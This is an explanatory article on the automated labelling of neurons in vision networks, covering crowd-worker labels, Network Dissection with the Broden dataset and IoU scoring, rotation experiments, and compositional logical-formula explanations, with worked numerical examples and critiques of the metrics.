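# Automated natural-language labelling of neurons in vision networks

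## What a neuron label is and how neurons were first labelled by hand

A neuron label is a word, formula or sentence that describes which images make one neuron of a vision network respond. A vision network is a program that takes in a picture and outputs, for instance, a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. A training procedure runs a million or more pictures with known answers through the network and adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs are mostly right. Because programmers don't write the network's rules themselves, they still have to work out what its parts compute after training. Labelling is an attempt to do this one neuron at a time. At first, people labelled neurons by looking at pictures and writing down what they saw. Since 2017, researchers have built programs to do it, because a single network can have thousands of neurons.

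### Layers, channels and activation maps

A vision network computes in steps called layers, each of which works on the numbers produced by the layer before it. Most of the early labelling work dealt with convolutional networks, in which each layer holds a set of filters, or small grids of weights. The first layer slides each filter across the picture, multiplies the numbers under it by the weights at each position and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of the picture resembles the pattern in the weights, and negative sums are set to zero. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a network whose first layer passes 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. After a step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, this layer outputs 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers, and the second layer's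 filters run over those grids.

Each of these grids is an activation map, and the filter and its map together make up a channel. In this literature, a channel counts as one neuron (many papers say "unit") because a single filter produces every number in the map, and the numbers differ only in which place in the picture they come from. For example, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) treats the 9,216 outputs of a network's fifth layer as 256 distinct units, each repeated at 36 positions. The layers near the end of such a network are usually fully connected, so each neuron in them takes in everything from the layer below and outputs one number per picture.

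A neuron's activation for a picture is either a single number or a map of numbers. Many labelling methods reduce a map to one number by taking its average or maximum (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*). This makes neurons easier to compare but discards where in the picture the response occurred.

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large collection of images, called the probing set, through the network and rank the images by how strongly they activate the neuron. The top-ranked images, or the regions of them that caused the response, are the neuron's exemplars. Zeiler and Fergus displayed nine exemplars per neuron. *Rich feature hierarchies* ranked about 10 million image regions and displayed the top 16.

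### What a correct label has to get right

If a neuron's exemplars all show lamps, the obvious label is "lamp". *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) opens with such a neuron, a detector of table lamps that is number 13 in one layer of a network trained to classify scenes. Labelling a neuron "lamp" means claiming that pictures with lamps activate it and that pictures without lamps do not. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) accordingly defines the goal of a label as a human-readable approximation of the function from the input to the neuron's activation.

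Exemplars give only partial evidence for a label. If all of the strongest images show lamps, nothing else in the probing set activates the neuron as strongly. But hundreds of other lamps may fail to activate it, and these would not appear among its exemplars. White vases may also activate it, but only enough to rank halfway down. And "furniture" or "household object" fits a row of lamps as well as "lamp" does.

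An early experiment tested both whether a neuron's activation was high for faces and whether it was low for other images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then searched it for a neuron that detects faces. This reversed the order of labelling, which starts with a neuron and looks for a concept. Their test set held 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest assorted objects. For every neuron, they tried 20 thresholds and measured how often being above or below the threshold correctly indicated whether an image was a face. The best neuron was right on 81.7% of the images, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face" and 74% for the best of 100,000 simple filters. When they removed images with faces from the training data and trained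 again, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

"Face" is therefore a good label for that neuron, but it is wrong on almost one image in five. Le and colleagues also displayed the 48 test images that activated the neuron most strongly, and took them as confirmation that it had learned faces. A reader could not estimate the error rate from those 48 images alone.

### What people saw in the exemplars

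A person looking at exemplars may also pick out the wrong feature. Zeiler and Fergus describe a neuron in their network's fifth layer for which the nine image patches that activate it most seem to have little in common. They traced its activations back through the network to the pixels that caused them, and found that the neuron responded to grass in the background. A person looking at the patches naturally attends to the foreground.

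Other neurons have no apparent common element in the images that activate them. One of the six neurons shown in *Rich feature hierarchies* fires on dog faces and on arrays of dots. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) also found such neurons, using an optimization procedure to generate images that activate a chosen neuron. For some neurons in the fully connected layers, the result was a hybrid, in one case of a yellow dog and a bathtub. The standard example today is a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* says that "as far as anyone can tell" cats and cars share no underlying feature that would explain it. That qualification is needed because calling a neuron polysemantic always depends on not having found a common element, and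 one may still exist. The grass neuron's images also seemed unrelated until someone noticed the grass, and a dog's dark eyes and nose look somewhat like an array of dots.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) raised a more radical doubt. It concluded that single neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents, and that the meaning lies in the space of the layer's outputs as a whole. A layer of *n* neurons outputs *n* numbers for a picture *x*, which can serve as the coordinates of a point φ(x) in *n*-dimensional space. The output of neuron *i* is the point's position along the *i*-th axis, written ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩. One can also measure along any other direction *v*. The result, ⟨φ(x), v⟩, is a weighted sum of all the neurons' outputs, and its exemplars are the images for which the sum is largest. Szegedy and colleagues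 compared the exemplars of random directions with those of single neurons, first in a network that reads handwritten digits and then in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. Both sets looked coherent. For example, one neuron's exemplars were digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction's were digits with a round stroke at the top.

If that is right, labelling single neurons is arbitrary, since one could label random mixtures of them just as well. But the evidence is thin. The experimenters looked at rows of pictures without counting how many were coherent, and they used no judges who were unaware of which rows came from neurons. People can find something in common in most rows of ten pictures, especially when the pictures show handwritten digits, so this inspection would give the same result whether or not neurons differ from random directions. Bau and colleagues later tested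 the claim by measurement, and their results contradicted it.

A weaker version of the idea has lasted. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes one explanation of polysemantic neurons. In this explanation, a network spreads each feature over several neurons, so a well-chosen combination of neurons can encode a single concept even when the individual neurons do not. Many individual neurons can still have a clear meaning under this explanation.

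### Crowd workers write the labels

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) was the first large attempt to label neurons systematically. It compared two networks of identical design. One had learned to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, street or art gallery, without any object labels.

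For each neuron, Zhou and colleagues took the images that activated it most strongly, out of about 200,000, and worked out which part of each image mattered. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in a different position each time, and recorded how much the activation changed. A large change meant that the patch was important. The important regions were much smaller than the network's design allows, at about 72 pixels across in the fifth layer compared with a possible 195. They then cropped the images to these regions, so that a worker would see, for example, a lamp rather than the whole bedroom.

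Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw 60 such cut-outs for each neuron. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six types of increasing complexity: simple elements and colours, textures, surfaces, object parts, objects, and scenes. Three images that did not activate the neuron were mixed in as a check, and workers could not submit the form without marking them as misfits. A neuron's "precision" was the share of images that fitted the theme, and around 60% of the neurons in each layer scored above 75%.

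Most neurons in the early layers detected colours and simple elements, while most in the later layers detected objects and scenes. Surprisingly, more neurons detected objects in the scene network than in the network trained to name objects. Of the 256 neurons in the scene network's fifth layer, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. The objects detected there were largely the ones most useful for telling scenes apart. Across object classes, the number of neurons detecting an object had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the most informative, compared with 0.54 for how often the object occurs in pictures. In the same layer, 115 neurons detected no object, and Zhou and colleagues left open whether these represented textures or parts, or whether their training was incomplete.

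The worker who invents a theme also decides which images fit it, and a vague theme can raise the precision figure by excluding fewer images. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this figure is actually recall if the label is treated as a prediction of when the neuron fires. It measures the share of strong activations that the label accounts for, but not how often images fit the label without activating the neuron. For example, each of the six lamp neurons responds to a particular type of lamp, so the label "lamp" fits the exemplars of all six but is broader than what any of them detects.

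As a partial remedy, Zhou and colleagues took 8,220 photographs in which people had already outlined and named the objects. They translated the workers' free-text tags into those names by hand, then measured how well the region where a neuron was active matched the outline of the object. For many neurons, the match was good. This second test did not require anyone to look at exemplars, and it would be easy to have a program run it for every name in the collection and keep the best match.

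The work of labelling by hand was reason enough to take that step. The network's five convolutional layers have 1,376 neurons, and at 60 images each, labelling them all once takes more than 80,000 judgements. This must be repeated for every new network, and the labels depend on the vocabulary each group of workers happens to use.

### The three choices behind every automatic label

Yan and colleagues write the task of an automated method as one formula:

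$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \ \mathrm{sim}(f, c; D)$$

Here *f* is the neuron, treated as a function from images to activations, and *c* is a candidate description, treated as a function from images to the probability that the description applies. *D* is the probing set of images, and *C* is the concept set, the list of candidate words or phrases. For each *c* in *C*, the method computes the similarity between *f* and *c* over the images in *D*, then returns the description with the highest similarity. The designer of a method therefore has to choose the images, the source of candidate descriptions and the similarity measure.

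A poor choice of probing set, concept set or score can produce a wrong label. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that in fact responds to markings particular to one hospital. If the marked X-rays in the probing set are also the ones with opaque lungs, no score can distinguish the two descriptions. If the concept set lacks "hospital marking", the method will return the best-scoring wrong label, even when the images show that the neuron responds to the marking. A score based only on exemplars, like the crowd workers' precision, doesn't measure how the neuron responds to other images.

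Methods differ most visibly in where their candidate labels come from, and *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) sorts them largely on that basis. Network Dissection uses the names people gave to regions of annotated images. Other methods have a language model write a description after the exemplars are known, so there is no fixed list and the formula holds only loosely. Still others use CLIP to check whether a description fits an image.

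*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Each network is an encoder, which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). Both encoders output vectors of the same length, so images and texts become points in one shared space. CLIP measures how close two vectors are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was trained on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. Each training step takes a batch of *N* = 32,768 images with their texts and adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lower that of the *N*² − *N* mismatched pairs. After training, the encoders can be used to compare any image with any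 phrase, even if nobody has annotated the image.

For neuron labelling, this removes the need for outlined objects, but the labels then depend on how well CLIP matches phrases to images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) still uses this approach. It crops the exemplars to the regions that matter, sorts them into clusters in case the neuron responds to more than one thing, and compares each cluster with every phrase in a predefined concept set by average cosine similarity. The two phrases with the highest similarity become hypotheses about that cluster.

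## Network Dissection, 2017: matching neurons to image regions labelled by people

Network Dissection automates the outline-matching test from the 2014 study of object detectors. Bau and colleagues gathered images in which people had labelled regions, using more than a thousand words in all. A program compares each neuron's active regions with the regions labelled with each word, then labels the neuron with the word that matches best.

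The annotated images are the probing set, and the names on them are the concept set, so one dataset determines both the images shown to the network and the labels its neurons can receive.

### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues assembled the collection, called Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), from five existing sets of annotated images. In most of them, annotators had outlined things pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

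| Category | Classes | Average images per class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Generated by program |

The five sets used different names for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged the labels so that each class was one English word. They joined synonyms, dropped position words such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only classes with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

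The class counts add up to 1,376, but a figure in the same paper describes testing a neuron on 1,197 segmentation tasks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, prints the same table and gives its total as 1,197. The table probably counts 179 words twice because they appear in more than one category. "Door", for example, could be an object or a part of a car. *Net2Vec* (2018), a later study on the same data, gives 682 Broden concepts without the scenes and textures, which is 179 fewer than the sum of 861 for the table's other four categories. Adding the 468 scenes and 47 textures to 682 gives 1,197.

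### From activation map to label

The program first runs every Broden image *x* through the network and records the activation map *A*ₖ(*x*) of each neuron *k*. It pools the neuron's activations from all positions in all images and finds the threshold *T*ₖ that only 0.5% of them exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each neuron has its own threshold, so a neuron whose outputs are large in general gains no advantage over one whose outputs are small.

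An activation map has far fewer positions than the picture has pixels. The program therefore enlarges the map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills each gap with a weighted average of the nearest known values. It places each known value at the centre of the patch of the picture that determines the neuron's activation at that position. Every pixel where the enlarged map reaches *T*ₖ becomes a 1 and every other pixel a 0. The result is a mask *M*ₖ(*x*) that marks the regions where the neuron is strongly active.

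The program compares this mask with the annotated region *L*_c(*x*) for every concept *c* in Broden. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the dataset before the division:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images that have at least one label from the same category as *c*. Without this rule, a lamp neuron's score would fall when the neuron responded to a lamp in a photograph from the texture collection, where nobody outlined objects.

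A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the highest-scoring one becomes the neuron's label. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count its "unique detectors", the number of different concepts detected by at least one neuron, so six lamp neurons add only one to the count. The method requires running the images through the network but no training.

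Suppose, for example, that the images with object labels contain 10 million pixels, and a neuron is active on 50,000 of them, or 0.5%. Lamps cover 100,000 pixels, and the neuron is active on 30,000 of those. The two regions together cover 50,000 + 100,000 − 30,000 = 120,000 pixels, so the IoU for "lamp" is 30,000 / 120,000 = 0.25. Some of the activation spills onto the tables under the lamps, covering 10,000 of the 300,000 table pixels, so the IoU for "table" is 10,000 / 340,000, or about 0.03. That is below the cutoff, so the neuron's label is "lamp".

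In this example, the neuron is inactive on 70,000 lamp pixels, which exemplars would never reveal but which lower its score considerably.

A score of 0.25 is high for a real neuron. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues show thirty detectors of houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes from three networks, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best examples overlap with the human outlines by only 30%, and that the 0.04 cutoff is low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues say that other cutoffs change how many neurons count as detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks. That is a good defence of the comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether to believe the label on a single neuron with a score of 0.05.

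### How the size of a concept limits its score

Part of the reason for the low scores is arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of pixels on which the neuron is active and *p* the share that the concept covers. The best possible case is for the smaller region to lie entirely inside the larger one, which gives

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(a, p)}{\max(a, p)}$$

With *a* fixed at 0.5%, a concept that covers 5% of the pixels can't score above 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1, even if every active pixel falls on it. A concept that covers more than 12.5% can't reach 0.04. For most categories these limits are approximate, since a neuron may be more active on the images annotated for a category than on the rest. The limits affect colours most. Each pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9% of the pixels and can't score above about 0.055, and the most common colours may be unable to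 reach 0.04.

The same cutoff is also much stricter for large concepts than for small ones. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, 42% of the neuron's active region must overlap it to reach an IoU of 0.04. If the concept covers only 0.5%, the neuron can get the label when just 8% of its active region overlaps the concept.

Zhou and colleagues chose the strict 0.5% threshold to bring out specific concepts. In the longer version of their paper, they tried thresholds from 0.25% to 4%. The smallest missed some objects, while looser ones moved many neurons to general labels such as colours and textures. At a loose threshold, a neuron that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses were both labelled "brown". The formula predicts some of this, because a larger active region raises the highest possible score for large concepts and lowers it for small ones. *Towards a fuller understanding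 of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) argues that size can't be the whole explanation, because masks built from a neuron's highest activations gave a different mix of label categories from masks of equal range built from its lowest. The weak activations that Network Dissection discards may therefore carry information of their own.

### How people judged the labels

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the AlexNet trained on scenes. They started with phrases from the 2014 study of object detectors, in which three crowd workers had described each of the same neurons and stated their confidence. The most common phrase became the neuron's human label or, if the workers disagreed, the phrase with the highest confidence. Raters then judged whether each label was valid, and only neurons with valid labels counted as interpretable.

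For each interpretable neuron, raters saw a word or phrase and 15 images with the most active regions highlighted. They answered yes or no to whether the word or phrase described most of the highlighted regions. The human labels and those from Network Dissection appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which were which.

| Layer | Neurons | Interpretable neurons | Human labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted | Accepted Network Dissection labels as a share of all neurons |
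|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 82% | 37% | 22% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 76% | 56% | 28% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 83% | 54% | 35% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 82% | 59% | 40% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 91% | 71% | 54% |

The two columns of acceptance rates cover only the interpretable neurons. The last column shows the neurons whose program label was accepted as a share of the whole layer. In conv5, raters accepted the program's label for 71% of the 194 interpretable neurons, or about 138, which is 54% of the layer's 256. Over all five layers, they accepted it for roughly 515 of 1,376 neurons, or 37%. This figure is a lower bound because nobody rated the program's labels for the neurons that people had failed to describe, and some of those labels may have been right.

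The comparison between human and program labels favours the human ones. A neuron entered the study only if raters had already approved its human label, so the 76% to 91% in the human column measures how often a second group of raters agreed with the first. The program's labels went through no such selection. On the other hand, a label only had to fit a neuron's strongest images, so one that was too broad could pass.

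The program did worst on textures. In conv5, raters accepted 96% of the human texture labels but only 39% of the program's, compared with 90% and 75% for objects. On the 21 scene neurons in that layer, the program did slightly better than people, at 86% against 81%. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, because its colours and textures match only a minority of the simple patterns that first-layer neurons detect. Some of the disagreements look like two descriptions of the same thing. For example, people labelled one conv4 neuron "horizontal lines" and another neuron "windows", while the program's labels were "crosswalk" and "chequered".

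### The rotation experiment

Szegedy and colleagues had judged by eye that single neurons are no more meaningful than random directions. Bau and colleagues had a score for every neuron, so they could test this claim with counts.

At each position in a picture, the 256 neurons of AlexNet's conv5 layer output a vector *f*(*x*) of 256 numbers. Bau and colleagues multiplied this vector by a random orthogonal matrix *Q*, a rotation that changes all the coordinates but preserves lengths and angles. To draw *Q* evenly from all the rotations of 256-dimensional space, they filled a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes the columns perpendicular and gives each a length of 1. Each coordinate of *Qf*(*x*) measures *f*(*x*) along one random direction, and they ran Network Dissection on all 256 coordinates as if they were neurons.

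The rotation leaves the network's answers unchanged. If *g* stands for all the later layers, one can define a new set of later layers by *g*′(*r*) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*), where *Q*ᵀ is the rotation that undoes *Q*. Then

$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^{\top}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

for every picture. If random directions were as meaningful as neurons, the number of unique detectors should also have stayed about the same. It fell by 80%. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, written *Q*^α with α between 0 and 1, which turn the coordinates only some of the way towards *Q*. The further they rotated, the fewer detectors remained.

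In the longer version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and it fell more in the scene network, which had more to begin with. To check that a network can learn from rotated features, they froze the lower layers of a scene network that was 50.3% accurate and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original features and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can therefore do its task about as well whether or not its neurons match concepts that people have names for.

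The same experiment suggests why the earlier inspection by eye found no difference between single neurons and mixtures of them. After the rotation, the best head detector was a mixture of neurons. Its top images look highly consistent, so someone who saw only those would have judged it as good as the best single neuron, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower.

This is strong evidence against the claim for conv5 of AlexNet, but it has limits. The count includes only Broden's concepts, so it misses random directions that respond to something real that Broden lacks. It also counts distinct concepts, so 80% fewer concepts need not mean 80% fewer matching directions. Most importantly, a combination of neurons chosen to match a concept could still match it better than any single neuron does, as one would expect if networks spread features over several neurons. Random directions are a weak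 comparison because random rotations are very unlikely to produce such a combination.

A later experiment showed that the result also depends on the type of layer. Most convolutional layers end with a step called ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and sets negative numbers to zero. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a layer's numbers before ReLU can be reproduced by a matching change after it. The only such invertible linear changes are reordering the neurons, multiplying any of them by positive numbers, or both. A general rotation doesn't qualify because it changes which numbers are negative, and therefore which ones ReLU sets to zero. Individual neurons in a layer that ends in ReLU therefore have a special role in the network's own computation. Without ReLU, the next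 layer can compensate for any rotation, so training has little reason to line concepts up with single neurons.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation on three networks trained to classify objects. The number of interpretable neurons fell with rotation, as before, in a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks end in ReLU. It didn't fall in a copy trained without ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function there. These last two networks had far fewer interpretable neurons in any orientation, so there was less room for a fall. Even so, the results suggest that Szegedy and colleagues' claim, which fails for AlexNet's conv5, may hold for some layers of other networks.

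### Detector counts across layers, networks and tasks

The program's counts agree with what crowd workers reported in 2014. In both, neurons in conv1 and conv2 mostly detect colours and textures, more neurons detect objects and parts by conv5, and the scene network has more object detectors.

Bau and colleagues also compared the last convolutional layers of four designs and ranked them by unique detectors, with ResNet first, then VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The ranking matches depth only roughly, and it depends heavily on the number of neurons. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short workshop paper, give the counts for objects alone:

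| Network | Training images | Neurons in the layer | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet (objects) | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places (scenes) | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet (objects) | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places (scenes) | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

ResNet detects about twice as many different objects as AlexNet when both learn scenes, but its layer has eight times as many neurons. For every 100 neurons, that is about four different objects in ResNet and 16 in AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the longer version that the count may favour large networks, and when they divide it by the number of neurons, VGG comes first. The advantage of scene training holds only partly in ResNet, where it yields more different objects (84 against 75) but fewer detectors in total (774 against 858). The 858 object detectors make up 42% of ResNet's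 layer, whereas according to the 2023 objection only a small fraction of its neurons pass the 0.04 cutoff.

Widening a layer can be enough to add concept detectors. When Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled conv5 to 768 neurons, they found detectors for many more concepts, and the network's accuracy stayed almost the same. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few more. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that further concepts may not help it classify scenes.

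The training task also affects what neurons detect. Some networks are trained without human labels, on tasks such as colouring in black-and-white photographs, reassembling a cut-up image or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The colouring network, whose input has no colour, had almost no colour detectors. The sound network had some detectors for people and cars, which are common sources of sound. Bau and colleagues take these results as a sign that neurons come to represent whatever the task requires.

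Networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's outputs during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the layer's coordinates. Networks with batch normalization don't always have few detectors, since ResNet uses it throughout and had the most of all.

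Labels can also change when a network is retrained for a new task. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects, retrained it on scenes, and found that 139 of the 256 neurons in conv5 kept their labels. Most of the others came to detect something that looks similar. For example, one neuron went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and was labelled "white" and then "crystalline" in between. The label "dog" was accurate for the images used at the time, but it left out whiteness, which the neuron still responded to after retraining.

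### Concepts that Broden lacks

Network Dissection can only return words that are in Broden. A neuron that responds to a missing concept either scores too low to count as a detector or is labelled with an overlapping concept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the corner of a room, which people often see but have no common name for. A concept can also be too specific. A neuron that responds to the legs of wooden stools may be very selective, but it covers so little of each chair that its score for "chair" stays low.

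A label can also cover only part of what a neuron responds to. One GoogLeNet neuron among the published examples responds to both horses and dogs, and a neuron labelled "airplane" responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. The method returns one word for each neuron and tests neurons one at a time, so it also misses any concept that a group of neurons represents jointly. The enlarged maps may be misaligned with the image by a few pixels, which matters more for small things than for large ones.

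In the 2017 version, people had to find and annotate at least ten images for each new word. Bau and colleagues planned to extend Broden with more concepts, and in 2020 they replaced the human outlines with outlines from a trained segmentation model.

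## From single words to logical formulas, 2020 to 2025

From 2020 on, researchers worked on two limits of Network Dissection. It labelled each neuron with a single word, and it needed outlines drawn by hand. Some researchers replaced the single word with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Others reduced the hand outlining by using a segmentation model, a network that assigns each pixel of a picture to a kind of thing, or by doing without outlines.

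### Outlines from a segmentation model

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran a segmentation model on photographs from Places365, which have scene names but no outlines. The model was trained on ADE20K, one of the annotated datasets in Broden. A fixed rule still turned pixel values into colour names. The score and the 0.04 cutoff stayed the same, but a neuron's active region now included the top 1% of its activations instead of the top 0.5%.

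The model could mark 335 kinds of object, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. Bau and colleagues created 1,340 of the parts by adding the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as separate concepts. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier, which has 512 neurons, they found detectors for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours. The looser threshold probably made it easier for neurons to count as colour detectors, because doubling the active region also doubles the highest IoU that an average colour can reach.

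A segmentation model can also outline objects in generated images. Bau and colleagues used one on images from a network that generates kitchen scenes, and in one layer they found 19 neurons that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects.

Someone still had to outline ADE20K, and the vocabulary still came from there. The model also makes mistakes of its own. Its regions overlap the human ones with a mean IoU of only 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If the segmentation model and the network under study both mistake white ellipsoids for airplanes, the neuron's score for "airplane" goes up. Bau and colleagues checked one airplane neuron, with an IoU of 9.0%, against human labels. On ImageNet, a simple threshold on its activation told airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. That is good evidence for this one label.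 (They also switched neurons off to see which scenes the network could no longer recognise, which tests something other than the label.)

### Searching for a formula

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the human outlines but replaced single-word labels with logical formulas that combine Broden's concepts pixel by pixel. "Sink OR bathtub" covers every pixel that belongs to either, "sink AND white" covers the white parts of sinks, and "sink AND NOT white" covers the parts that are not white. Each formula therefore defines a region, which the program compares with the neuron's active region by IoU, as before.

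There are too many possible formulas to search easily. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach each new one, there are about 12 billion ways to chain three different concepts. Mu and Andreas used beam search to avoid scoring them all. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with every concept and every operator, scores the results, and keeps the best ten again, repeating this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

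Suppose, for example, that a neuron is active on 100,000 pixels, that there are only four concepts, and that the beam keeps two candidates instead of ten. All areas are in thousands of pixels:

| Step | Candidate | Area | Overlap with active region | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 80 | 30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | sheep | 60 | 24 | 0.18 |
| 1 | animal | 400 | 60 | 0.14 |
| 1 | white | 900 | 70 | 0.08 |
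| 2 | dog OR sheep | 140 | 54 | 0.29 |
| 2 | dog AND white | 32 | 28 | 0.27 |
| 2 | sheep AND white | 40 | 23 | 0.20 |
| never tried | animal AND white | 80 | 56 | 0.45 |

After step 1, the program keeps "dog" and "sheep". After step 2, its best formula is "dog OR sheep", with an IoU of 54 / (100 + 140 − 54) = 0.29. A third step would find "(dog OR sheep) AND white", at 0.42. But the neuron responds to white animals, and "animal AND white" scores higher with only two concepts. The program never tests that formula because it drops "animal" and "white" at step 1, where each scores poorly on its own.

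Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU rose by 68%, from 0.059 with single words to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas gave only small further gains. The best single word for neuron 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but the neuron detects sports fields in general. Its ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, includes pitches, baseball fields and courts for volleyball, tennis and badminton, and excludes football fields and railings.

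### What a longer formula adds

A higher IoU doesn't necessarily mean a better description, because lengthening a formula can hardly ever lower its best score. The program can always attach "AND NOT" with a concept that never appears alongside the others, which changes nothing. It's also easy to see how little a new concept has to contribute. Let *I* be the area that the formula shares with the active region and *U* the area they cover together. Attaching a concept with OR adds *i* pixels on which the neuron is active and *e* pixels on which it isn't. The score rises if

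$$\frac{I+i}{U+e} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \frac{i}{e} > \frac{I}{U}$$

At the average single-word score of 0.059, a concept passes if the neuron is active on more than about 5.6% of the pixels the concept adds. This is eleven times the 0.5% of pixels on which the neuron is active overall, so a common concept that passes is probably related to the neuron. But many of Broden's concepts appear in only a few dozen images, so a few unusual images could be enough to get one into the formula.

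*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* warns that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially, so it also compares single words with three-concept formulas on other measures. Average IoU rose from 0.05 for single words to 0.08 for the formulas. But the share of the neuron's active region that the label covers barely changed, from 14% to 15%, and the share of images matching the label in which the neuron was active fell from 58% to 53%.

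The formulas also make neurons look more distinct than they may be. When Mu and Andreas used single words, only 42% of the labels belonged to just one neuron, and 15 neurons shared the label "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique, and with ten, all of them were. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that neurons are specialised. They may be right, but with billions of formulas available, small differences between two similar neurons would also be enough to give them different labels.

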